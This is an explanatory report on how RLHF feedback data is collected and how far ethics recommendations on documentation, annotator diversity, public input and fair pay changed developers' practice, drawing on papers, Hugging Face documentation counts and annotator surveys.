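# Whether Academic Ethics Recommendations Changed How AI Feedback Data Is Collected

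## How feedback data is made and what ethics researchers asked for

Large language models get most of their knowledge by learning to predict the next word in text. After this stage, a model can continue a passage fluently but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers therefore train it further, partly on judgments of its answers. These judgments, made by people or other models, are called feedback data. Developers pay people, called annotators, to judge, rank, write or correct answers. They typically produce preference comparisons, each a judgment of which of two or more answers to the same prompt is best.

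The usual way of training on these comparisons, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known after ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022. It is now only one part of this later training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) places it alongside training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Preference comparisons matter most where no such check exists, as with tone, tact, or which of two poems is better.

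Since about 2018, researchers have published recommendations on how developers should document feedback data, whose judgments they should collect, how they should pay for them and what say the public should have. Outsiders rarely see how the data is produced, and whether the recommendations changed practice depends on who controls each step.

### The steps and the people behind them

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The case is old but remains one of the best described. Later pipelines use much more machine-made data, but the order of the steps is recognisably the same.

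Collecting feedback data starts with prompts, and whoever supplies them determines which questions annotators judge. OpenAI took most of its prompts from what customers had typed into its Playground, a web page for trying out models, where a recurring notice warned that the company might train on their prompts. Annotators wrote the rest. About 33,000 prompts went into the comparison stage. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of developers' published documents, reports that Anthropic's annotators in 2022 instead made up their prompts during live conversations with the model.

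The model then generates several answers to each prompt (between four and nine at OpenAI). Developers prefer answers from a recent version of the model in training because, Lambert explains, it learns less from comparisons between another model's answers. This makes the process harder to reform, since collection has to fit between one version of the model and the next, and a developer cannot easily pause it to recruit different people.

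Guidelines define what "better" means for annotators. At OpenAI, the researchers wrote the guidelines and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They also decided which aims took priority when they conflicted. Annotators put helpfulness to the user first when they judged training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model therefore took on the researchers' preferences as well as the annotators'.

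Developers often hire annotators through a vendor, a company that recruits and manages them. OpenAI found its roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and the vendor Scale AI. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an earlier OpenAI model that answered questions using a web browser, reports that 10 contractors from Upwork supplied about a quarter of the data and 46 from the vendor Surge AI supplied about three quarters. The five busiest people supplied around half of all the data. Lambert, describing such purchases from the buyer's side, says that the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions and the data arrives in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches than of the late ones. A contract of about $500,000 counts as small.

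The annotator reads the answers and ranks them. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so one person can produce a lot of data in a single sitting. Some interfaces offer a scale from "much better" to "much worse", though developers often reduce the result to a win or loss before training. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Because of cost, most comparisons went to only one contractor each, so nobody knows whether a second person would have judged them differently.

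The comparisons train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, which is higher for answers that annotators would probably prefer. In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for changing it too much. No annotator takes part in this step, but the judgments of about 40 people still affect the finished model through the reward model's scores.

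In AI feedback, a model replaces the annotator at the comparison step. It reads the prompt and the answers and picks the better answer, usually by following written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, those principles come from a constitution, a developer's written statement of how its model should behave.

### Why the choice of annotators matters

Most reward models rest on a formula from the statistics of paired contests, the Bradley–Terry model. If rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

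P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^-(rA - rB))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Training adjusts the scores until the formula's probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If many annotators judge the same pair and a share p of them prefer A, the best fit puts A's score above B's by the natural logarithm of p/(1 - p), which is negative when most prefer B.

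The makeup of an annotator pool can change which answer the majority prefers. In a hypothetical example, two groups of annotators read the same two answers to a question about how bluntly to criticise a religious custom. Members of group X prefer answer A 90% of the time, and members of group Y prefer it 30% of the time. In a pool that is 80% X, the share preferring A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. In a pool that is 20% X, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

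| Pool of annotators | Share preferring A | Reward gap (rA - rB) | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All X | 90% | +2.20 | A |
| 80% X, 20% Y | 78% | +1.27 | A |
| One third X, two thirds Y | 50% | 0 | neither |
| 20% X, 80% Y | 42% | -0.32 | B |
| All Y | 30% | -0.85 | B |

The trained preference reverses although nobody changed their mind and the guidelines stayed the same. A standard reward model receives the prompt and the answer but no information about who judged them, so its scores would not reveal that the 80% pool contained a minority who mostly preferred B. If the developer gives each pair to three randomly chosen annotators and keeps only the majority verdict, A's win rate in the pool that is 80% X rises from 78% to about 88%, and the gap grows from +1.27 to about +1.96.

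The InstructGPT evidence on how far real annotators differ in this way is mildly reassuring. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the training groups to 69.6% on the held-out group. But all the annotators had passed the same screening test, which favoured people who agreed with the researchers, so the result is weak evidence about groups as far apart as X and Y.

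### Four families of recommendation

The oldest request made specifically of dataset builders is for documentation. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and tests. A datasheet contains answers to questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, creation and proper use. The questions on collection cover who did the work (students, crowdworkers, contractors), how much they earned, and whether an ethics board reviewed the project. Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset builders to read the questions before collecting anything, so that the answers could still change the plan, and they opposed automating the process for the same reason. They also cautioned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, which is often overlooked in later discussion.

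A second request concerns variety among annotators and how their disagreements are handled. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) makes this request. It measured how well individual annotators agreed with the majority label in three existing datasets of texts marked for hate speech, sentiment or emotion. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for complete agreement. On whether a text expressed disgust, 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3. On sentiment, White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a difference that was statistically significant but not large. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. These data strongly support the claim that majority votes lose individual views, but give weaker support to the claim that they lose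 the views of whole social groups. None of the three datasets contains preference comparisons between model answers.

Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore recommended that dataset makers release every annotator's individual labels, add information on annotators' social backgrounds where they can do so responsibly, and document how they recruited, selected and assigned people. These are requests to publish information, not to hire a more varied pool of annotators. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), by the same three researchers, added the technical argument that majority votes can give opposite labels to two sentences with similar content, which adds noise to training and discards the consistency of each annotator's judgments. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, still describes majority voting as the standard way to settle disagreements.

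Public input concerns an earlier step, deciding who should write the guidelines that annotators (or models) apply. Rahwan (2017) made the early case for it in *Society-in-the-Loop*. Rahwan argued that putting a human operator in charge of an automated system works when everyone agrees on the goal, such as landing a plane safely. When a system affects a whole society, its members first have to settle how to trade off their values and who gets the benefits and bears the burdens. Rahwan wanted tools that would let the public state these expectations and then check whether systems met them. The examples were self-driving cars and news filters, since chatbots trained on preferences did not yet exist as products. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gave the idea a philosophical basis, arguing that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite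 their moral disagreements, rather than to discover the true moral principles.

Some of the earliest criticism of participation came from its supporters. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and warns of "participation-washing", in which a company takes credit for involving people without giving them anything. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) propose judging any exercise by its reciprocity, reflexivity and duration, and by how far it empowers participants. They also object to treating such exercises as a substitute for democratic government and regulation. This objection matters for exercises like *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which trained a model on principles from members of the US public, because a developer can adopt the full procedure and still control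 every decision about what to do with the result.

The fourth family is fair pay and conditions. Partnership on AI, a body that technology companies set up to agree on good practice, ran workshops on the subject in autumn 2020, according to its post *Developing Guidance for Responsible Data Enrichment Sourcing*. "Data enrichment" is its term for annotation and related work. The white paper *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services* (2021) followed, and then five guidelines, which the organisation lists in *Feedback on PAI's Guidelines and Resources*:

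- pay every worker above the local living wage
- run a pilot before launching a project
- choose workers suited to the task
- give them verified instructions or training materials
- set up clear and regular channels of communication

Most of these recommendations directly benefit developers, since pilots and clear instructions improve the data. A living wage, by contrast, costs money, and where a vendor sets the wages, a developer can guarantee one only by writing it into the contract.

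### A scale for uptake

The recommendations differ too much for a simple verdict of adopted or ignored. Uptake, meaning how far a recommendation got with a given developer, has five steps:

1. Cited: a paper or policy from the developer mentions the recommendation, and nothing shows that anyone acted on it.
2. Disclosed once: the developer publishes the recommended information for one dataset or model and does not keep it up for the successors.
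3. Piloted: the developer tries the practice in an experiment whose results stay out of its released models.
4. Used in a released model: judgments or rules gathered in the recommended way went into training a model that people outside the company can use.
5. Standing practice: the developer does it as a matter of course, and the evidence covers more than one model.

InstructGPT is an example of the lowest step. Ouyang and colleagues sympathetically discuss Gabriel's argument for fair principles, call for more research, and say they trained the model on the user's inferred intention "for simplicity".

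A grade on this scale reflects only what the evidence supports, so a company may have done more than its grade shows. A company could pay annotators well for years and get no grade because it published nothing about it. It is especially hard for outsiders to tell whether data was used only in a pilot or also in a released model. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that never reaches a final model, so even careful documentation of a data collection does not show that anyone trained a product on the data.

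### What the evidence can show

Company documents are the most direct source. They include research papers, policies, model cards (short statements of a model's intended use, tests and limits) and system cards (longer documents that developers publish at a release). Only the developer knows which data it used, so specific statements with numbers are useful evidence. But the company also chooses which numbers to report. OpenAI reported that 56 people contributed to WebGPT and that five of them did half the work. The first figure alone would have been true, but readers would have pictured a much broader group.

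Asking the same questions about many papers lets an auditor compare developers. Chalkidis asked ten questions about the documentation of six model families from five companies, including who chose the objectives, how the company hired annotators and whether it published the data. Most of the informative answers came from the early papers, and later reports contained more about benchmark results and new capabilities. This is good evidence that disclosure declined, but it cannot show that the practices themselves got worse. Auditors can also misread papers. Chalkidis finds it unclear how OpenAI collected comparisons from customers who had no guidelines or training, but in the original paper the customers supply the prompts, and the hired annotators rank the answers.

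Interviews with practitioners can reveal information that no company publishes, including why a team gave up on an idea. Interviewees know their own projects, often speak anonymously, and may have signed confidentiality agreements. A dozen interviews can establish that an obstacle exists, but they are poor evidence of how common it is.

Outsiders can inspect released datasets most closely, but how much they can check depends on the form of release. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four forms: a single merged label for each item, the split of votes, each annotator's anonymous labels, and those labels with information on the annotators' backgrounds. Outsiders can test whether minority views were lost only with the last two forms, and can link those views to social groups only with the last. Feedback data is seldom released in any form. Of the six model families in Chalkidis's audit, only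 Anthropic's Claude had a published set of preference comparisons. That set has about 160,000 comparisons from research in 2022, and there is no guarantee that later Claude models were trained on similar data. Developers are not always free to release their data, as Lambert reports that the default terms of vendor contracts often forbid open release.

A recurring difficulty is how to interpret missing information. Chalkidis had to enter "N/A" for six of the ten questions about Gemma, Google's family of openly downloadable models. However, the Gemma reports refer readers to the work on Gemini, Google's main family, whose documents answer some of them, so part of the gap is probably due to cross-referencing. OpenAI's GPT-4 report mentions new comparison data for the reward models but gives no details about the people who produced it. Somebody recruited and instructed those annotators under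 some policy, so the right entry is "not disclosed" rather than "not done". Competition, legal caution, a vendor's contract or lack of interest could each explain the omission.

A company that paid every annotator a living wage, or kept every dissenting judgment, would have some reason to advertise it. If several of its reports in a row don't mention such a practice, the company probably doesn't follow it, though the omission doesn't prove this.

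## Datasheets and model cards: how widely they are used and what they leave out

A documentation template makes missing information easier to notice, because readers can compare its questions with the answers. Four templates are relevant to feedback data: datasheets, data statements, model cards and CrowdWorkSheets. Datasheets and model cards have had the most influence on companies and platforms, but they contain little about annotators, so a developer can complete both and still leave out most of what ethics researchers wanted to know.

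### What each template covers

Gebru and colleagues arranged the datasheet questions by the stages of a dataset's life, from its motivation through collection and labelling to maintenance. Typical examples are "For what purpose was the dataset created?" and "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" One question directly concerns annotators, covering who collected the data and what they were paid. Later questions cover notice, consent and withdrawing consent, with an instruction to skip them if the dataset does not relate to people. It is unclear whether preference comparisons relate to people. Each one records a person's opinion, but a developer could reasonably argue that the data concerns model answers and skip the consent questions.

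*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a separate template for datasets of written or spoken language. Gebru and colleagues credit Bender and Friedman with the point that it may be worth recording the native language or socioeconomic status of the people who label such data. The template is still being developed, and the third version, in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024), has one element for the demographics of language users and another for those of annotators. For feedback data, this would mean describing the people who typed the prompts separately from the people who ranked the answers.

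Model cards describe the finished model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document of one or two pages in nine sections, including intended use, training data, evaluation data and ethical considerations. Its main recommendation was that developers report test results separately for different groups of people, and for combinations such as age and gender. The card would also list uses for which the model is unsuitable.

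The paper explicitly leaves the annotators' identity, instructions, pay and level of agreement to the dataset's documentation. It also accepts that developers may be unable to describe their training data in detail. This arrangement works if the developer publishes the dataset with a datasheet. But developers rarely publish feedback data, and when they don't, the model card refers readers to a document that may not exist.

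*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) lists 25 questions specifically about annotation. It starts from the view that annotators are not interchangeable and cites earlier studies as support. In one, people with ties to Chicago communities judged images from the Twitter accounts of gang-involved young people differently from social work students who had trained for the task. In another, medical experts were more likely than laypeople to mark a text as stating a medical relation when it did not, because they already knew the relation was real. The medical study is more useful to AI developers because the task looks objective, yet expertise made this error more likely.

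The difference between the two dataset templates is clearest when their questions stand side by side.

| Topic | Datasheet | CrowdWorkSheets |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Amount | Amount, and any pay standard the developer considered |
| Instructions | No direct question | Exact wording, and how the developer checked that it was clear |
| Selection of annotators | No direct question | Viewpoints the developer sought or screened out |
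| Annotators' backgrounds | No direct question | Summary statistics, and whether backgrounds may have affected the judgments |
| Disagreement | No direct question, but one on whether the raw data was saved | Analysis of disagreement, and how individual answers became final labels |
| Withdrawal | For people the data relates to | For annotators |

Díaz and colleagues illustrate their questions with an imaginary dataset of 20,000 English tweets that annotators rate for toxicity. The developers in the example recruit people who have experienced online harassment, aim for a rough gender balance, and reserve at least 10% of places for people over 65. They use a platform that guarantees a living wage. They also choose several tweets they consider unambiguously toxic and reject any annotator who disagrees.

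OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT had a similar effect, since it favoured people who agreed with the researchers. A developer who follows CrowdWorkSheets may still screen people this way but has to document it, so readers can judge whether the screening removed careless workers or people with a different opinion.

Suppose a developer publishes comparisons from the earlier hypothetical pool of annotators, 80% from group X and 20% from group Y, with a conscientious datasheet. Readers would learn that contractors did the work, what they earned and what the data was for, but not that most of group Y preferred answer B. The datasheet's question about raw data might lead them to the individual votes, but they could not link those votes to a group without information on annotators' backgrounds. The CrowdWorkSheets questions on the makeup of the pool, patterns of disagreement and how final labels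 were constructed would together reveal the problem, provided the developer had looked for it.

### From papers to company forms

Companies influenced the datasheet before it was finished. Gebru and colleagues tested their questions with product teams at two large US technology companies and found that teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were in a separate section. The researchers therefore moved those questions into the other sections. After comments from outside lawyers, they also replaced questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones.

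By January 2020, Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun piloting datasheets inside product teams, according to the same paper. This is the third step on the scale of uptake, but the pilots were for datasets in general rather than feedback data.

The templates also spread as their authors moved between companies and projects. Gebru did much of the work on datasheets at Microsoft, then moved to Google and co-wrote the model card paper there. Andrew Zaldivar, a Google co-author of that paper, later helped design the company's own form for datasets. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes 24 months of work with 12 teams, which produced 22 cards for datasets in production settings. The three researchers turned the recurring questions into a template covering 31 aspects of a dataset and surveyed 191 colleagues on which aspects mattered most.

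They also brought together 30 of the company's experts on creating and using datasets. None could name any exemplary documentation, though they quickly came up with examples of poor documentation.

Pushkarna and colleagues report that writing the cards led some teams to reconsider their data, for example because a high percentage of values were unknown or because the teams had to agree on the terms used in labelling. This is encouraging, but the report comes from the people who designed the form and helped the teams fill it in. Twenty-two cards in two years is also a modest number for a company of Google's size. The cards cover image, language, tabular, video, audio and relational datasets, with no separate category for preference comparisons, so the total does not show how Google documents its feedback data.

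Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, made documentation part of its website. It displays each model's description file under the heading "Model Card" and provides templates for both models and datasets. Academic authors were directly involved, including Angelina McMillan-Major, who co-wrote the data statements guide and was first author of a 2021 paper on the Hugging Face templates. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) later used that paper as its standard for judging dataset cards. The dataset template has fields for the annotation process, the tools and the annotators, so anyone who uploads a preference dataset sees these fields when publishing it.

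### How many developers fill in the forms

Three studies, two of them by overlapping teams, counted documentation on Hugging Face between July 2022 and March 2023. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues covered both models and datasets. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) counted model cards, and *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) counted dataset cards.

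| Count | Date | Total on the platform | With documentation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | July 2022 | 55,280 | 21,902 | 39.62% |
| Models, Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 74,970 | 32,111 | 42.8% |
| Datasets, Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | July 2022 | 6,758 | 1,925 | 28.48% |
| Datasets, Yang and colleagues | March 2023 | 24,065 | 7,433 | 30.9% |

The counts are consistent, but they are old, and the shares could easily be different in 2026 because the platform was growing so fast. In the ten weeks after Yang and colleagues took their count, the number of datasets rose by half, to 35,973.

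In March 2023, 14,011 datasets had a card, but 6,578 of those cards were empty. Most resources on the platform had no description, but the most downloaded ones usually had some documentation. Datasets with a non-empty card received 95.0% of all dataset downloads, and models with a card received 90.5% of all model downloads.

More popular datasets also tend to have more complete cards. Among the 7,433 non-empty dataset cards, 86.0% of those for the 100 most downloaded datasets had text in all five suggested sections, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Yang and colleagues used a program that checked for any text under each section title, so a single sentence was enough for a section to count. In the cards of the 100 most downloaded datasets, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up 2.1% of the text, while descriptions of the dataset and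 its structure made up about 70%.

The best evidence on how often dataset cards describe annotators comes from two members of Lang Oreamuno's team, who read a random sample of 321 non-empty cards and found information on annotators in 12% of them. Since only 28.48% of datasets had a non-empty card, this suggests that about 3.4% of all datasets on the platform included such information. That estimate somewhat understates how often builders document annotators when there are any, because some datasets consist of plain text or measurements that nobody annotated. But the cards also often omitted information that applies to every dataset. Only 18% identified who produced the source data, and 21% named the people who assembled the dataset.

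Model cards have a similar imbalance. Of the 32,111 cards that Liang and colleagues examined, 74.3% had a section on training, 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. The share with a training section was rising over time, while the shares for limitations and evaluation were falling. Sections on environmental impact were the rarest, at 2.0%, and in 542 of those 639 cards a model-building tool had inserted standard text.

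Developers reported emissions when a tool did it for them but rarely did so otherwise. Reporting annotators' pay and backgrounds is harder to automate because a program that trains a model has no access to that information.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, tested whether the "Model Card" heading makes a difference by checking 132 model documents against 22 yes-or-no questions based on the original proposal. The sample had 50 cards from Hugging Face, 28 from companies and 24 from GitHub, a code-sharing site, where the developers had chosen the format themselves. The other 30 documents, included for comparison, were ordinary GitHub descriptions that did not mention model cards.

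On average, the Hugging Face cards were about as informative as the ordinary descriptions. Only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias, and Hugging Face's own staff had written at least four of them on behalf of the models' creators. The company cards and the voluntary GitHub cards contained more, probably because their writers were told to produce them or cared about the subject. Even so, fewer than 10% of all 132 documents described how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem.

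The researchers did not follow links to papers, and 45 of the documents linked to a paper without summarising it. Some of the missing details are presumably in those papers, but a default heading still seems to have little effect by itself.

### Whether documentation changes behaviour

Gebru and colleagues hoped that the questions in datasheets would make dataset builders think, and perhaps change their plans. The evidence for this is thin. *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation* (Chang and Custis, 2022) cites a study by Boyd as evidence that datasheets help engineers recognise and understand ethical problems in training data. This supports the idea that datasheets make builders think, but an engineer who notices that all the annotators come from one country still needs the authority, budget and time to recruit others.

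Bhat and colleagues tested DocML, an add-on they built for the notebooks in which data scientists write and test code. It displays the sections of a model card beside the code, explains each one when the user points at it, links to good examples, and warns the user when they export a card with empty sections. Sixteen people who had already learned about model cards took part, half with the tool and half without. Each received a notebook with a poor model card, chose between two models and completed the documentation, then built a new model and updated the card.

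Three of the eight people with DocML added material on ethics, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity as inputs, and nobody in the other group did. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. If three of the sixteen would have written about ethics anyway, random assignment would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten.

The tool did not make people more accurate either. The researchers planted three inconsistencies in the original card, and the group using DocML corrected nine in total, compared with ten in the group without it. The exercise took about an hour, so it cannot show whether reminders still work after months of use, when people may have learned to dismiss them.

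Developers might also write documentation out of self-interest, if it attracts users. Liang and colleagues tested whether it does by adding detailed cards to 42 popular models with little or no documentation and comparing their downloads with those of 92 similar models. In one batch of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. In the other batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models.

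The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This is not very convincing, because they uploaded the smaller batch only a week later and its three-week follow-up also included the holiday. The strong correlation between documentation and downloads may exist mostly because developers of popular models take more trouble over them.

A second difficulty with the commercial argument is that it depends on users who choose between models or datasets by reading about them, and feedback data that a developer keeps private has no such users. Its datasheet would benefit auditors, researchers and the developer's own staff.

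### Why most documentation tools stay unused

*From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on documenting datasets and found 51 different tools, 31 of which appeared between 2022 and 2024. It argues that the way researchers design these tools hinders their adoption.

The tools' designers disagree about the purpose of documentation, which is part of the problem. Some want to make dataset builders reflect, others want to help users check the dataset, and others want to fix badly kept records. Few offered evidence that their tool achieved any of this. Most made general forms and left the people filling them in to adapt them. In 30 of the 51 cases, the designers did not mention involving prospective users or other affected people. Only two described gathering such people's views and using them in the design.

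Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues also found that designers seldom discuss how much work their tools require, and leave fitting them into a company's existing systems for later. An experienced Hugging Face employee needed about 40 minutes for each model card in the download experiment, while one estimate for a template of FactSheets, IBM's form for AI services, is six to 24 hours.

The review relies on what designers wrote about their own tools, so it can identify plausible obstacles but not measure how much each one matters. Its account fits the Hugging Face results, where everyone had access to a form but most people left it blank.

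Timing is a particularly serious obstacle to documenting feedback data. A datasheet suits a finished, released dataset, while preference comparisons may arrive in weekly batches from changing annotators, who judge a newer version of the model each time. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that data that changes very often would require different questions and a different workflow. A developer could record the annotator pool and instructions for every batch, but would have to do so as part of the purchasing process, because no engineer could reconstruct them afterwards from the finished file.

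The other obstacle is access to information. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues point out that the datasheet question on pay assumes whoever fills in the form can consult the institution's records. When a vendor hires the annotators, those records may belong to another company. The engineer who writes the datasheet may know what the developer paid the vendor but not what the vendor paid the annotators.

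Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues conclude that institutions rather than individual employees should be responsible for documentation. Without institutional support, people tend to adapt the form to the information they already have. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), a version for machine translation, was meant for experts who might not have created the dataset they were describing. It omits the question about who collected the data and what they were paid, on the grounds that dataset publishers rarely provide the answer.

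## What AI developers disclose about their annotators

No common form of documentation requires developers to describe their annotators. Some developers did so anyway for a few years, in the appendices of their research papers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all surveyed annotators between 2020 and 2022 and published the results. The documents released with their later models contain far less about annotators, often only a sentence or two mentioning contractors or vendors.

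### The surveys of 2020 to 2022

OpenAI published an early survey of its annotators in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a paper about training a model to write summaries that people prefer. The survey was optional and anonymous, and OpenAI told annotators that it would not affect hiring or firing. The respondents had a range of backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American. The paper argues that as developers apply human feedback to tasks on which people disagree, the annotators should include members of the groups the model will affect.

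OpenAI's disclosure is close to what ethics researchers wanted. Prabhakaran and colleagues published their request for information on annotators' backgrounds a year after it, but Bender and Friedman had made a similar request in 2018. That earlier request could have influenced OpenAI, or OpenAI could have reached the idea independently.

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues surveyed the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT, and 19 responded. Anthropic published a similar survey in its first RLHF paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). About 30 of Anthropic's annotators were a "select" group that regularly received high-priority tasks, while a larger general group mostly did red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into giving harmful answers.

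| | InstructGPT | Anthropic, select group | Anthropic, general group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| Women | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| University degree | 89% | 71% | 64% |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| Black | 11% | 4% | 9% |

Anthropic's annotators were all in the United States, while OpenAI's came from at least ten countries. In OpenAI's survey, 52.6% of respondents identified as Southeast Asian and 31.6% as White, and some chose more than one ethnicity. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and seven other countries had one respondent each.

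Chalkidis mistakenly reports that 53% of the annotators were based in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. The 53% is the share who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, and the 17% is the share with US nationality. Neither figure shows where the annotators lived. The ethnicity figure is also hard to interpret, because the published table has no category for South Asians and some of the Bangladeshi respondents probably chose Southeast Asian as the nearest option.

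Only 19 of about 40 contractors replied, which also leaves a lot of uncertainty. Ten respondents identified as Southeast Asian, so the share among all the contractors could be anywhere from about 25%, if none of the nonrespondents were Southeast Asian, to about 78%, if all of them were. Anthropic's figures for its select group are more complete, with 28 replies from around 30 people.

A larger problem is that these tables show how many annotators belong to each group, but not how many of the judgments used to train the reward model came from each group. Anthropic hired about half of its select annotators through Upwork and the other half through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, but the Mechanical Turk annotators usually supplied 80–85% of each week's comparisons. They chose to do more work, and because they were paid per task rather than per hour, they had a reason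 to finish conversations quickly. If the two groups differed in age or education, the survey would misrepresent whose preferences the model learned.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), another Anthropic paper, reports an even more uneven distribution, with about 50 of its 324 annotators producing roughly 80% of the attacks on the model. The paper also compares its annotators with the US census. White people were slightly over-represented (79% against 75.8%), but people with a degree were twice as common as in the general population (66% against 32.9%).

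Google published similar information in *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on its conversational models, with separate figures for different annotation tasks. In the conversation-collection task, 86% of volunteers answered the optional survey. The paper acknowledges that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented and that annotators might not reflect the model's users. It suggests broader recruiting or statistical estimation as possible remedies.

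### What else the early papers revealed

Ouyang and colleagues also explained how they selected annotators. Candidates flagged sensitive content, ranked answers and wrote answers to sensitive prompts. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgments and a writing score of 6 out of 7. OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so the researchers asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. This added some variety to the selection but relied on candidates' assessments of their own knowledge.

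The paper also describes the people who wrote the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI's customers came from a waitlist that started with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks. The paper thanks nearly 40 annotators by name.

OpenAI also published its annotation guidelines, which Chalkidis found no other audited developer had done in full. In the excerpt in the paper, OpenAI advises annotators to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. However, these guidelines were for the final evaluations, and those used for training ranked OpenAI's aims in a different order.

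Anthropic published excerpts and screenshots of its instructions to annotators, and mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It also had annotators review each other's conversations to measure the quality of their work, but reported that agreement between the original annotator and the reviewer was a poor guide to quality. Annotators who raised difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores because the choice between answers was harder. A developer who dismissed annotators for low agreement could therefore lose those asking the most demanding questions.

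Anthropic also released its comparisons, which OpenAI did not do for InstructGPT. The data records which answer the annotator chose and which they rejected. Anthropic collected no identifying information with its survey, so nobody can link survey responses to these choices and test whether, for example, older annotators preferred different answers. However, this did protect annotators' privacy.

### An audit of six model families

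Chalkidis followed six model families from their first documented use of human feedback to 2025: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama, and Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba. The ten questions were:

1. What objectives should the model meet?
2. Who chose them?
3. Which takes priority when they conflict?
4. How does the annotation process work?
5. How does the developer hire, select and prepare annotators?
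6. How does it choose the prompts?
7. Does it filter the preference data?
8. How much data did it collect?
9. How does it use the data in training?
10. Does it publish the data?

Each answer was graded from 0 to 4, where 0 meant no information, 1 and 2 meant limited information that was very or mostly vague, 3 meant a largely complete answer with a few unclear points, and 4 meant a complete answer that met open science standards. Only GPT, Claude and Llama had high-quality information in their early documents. Disclosure fell substantially or stopped in later releases of all three.

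The answers about hiring and preparing annotators show the pattern clearly.

| Family | Fullest account of annotators | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | InstructGPT (2022): number, screening, survey | GPT-4 to GPT-5: no further information |
| Claude | RLHF research (2022): recruitment, survey | Claude 3 and 4: platforms manage the annotators, who compare, evaluate and attack answers |
| Llama | Llama 2 (2023): tests of reading, writing and judgment | Llama 3 and 4: no further information on hiring |
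| Gemini | Gemini 1: considered diversity in "certain" projects | No further information |
| Gemma | None | None |
| Qwen | None | None |

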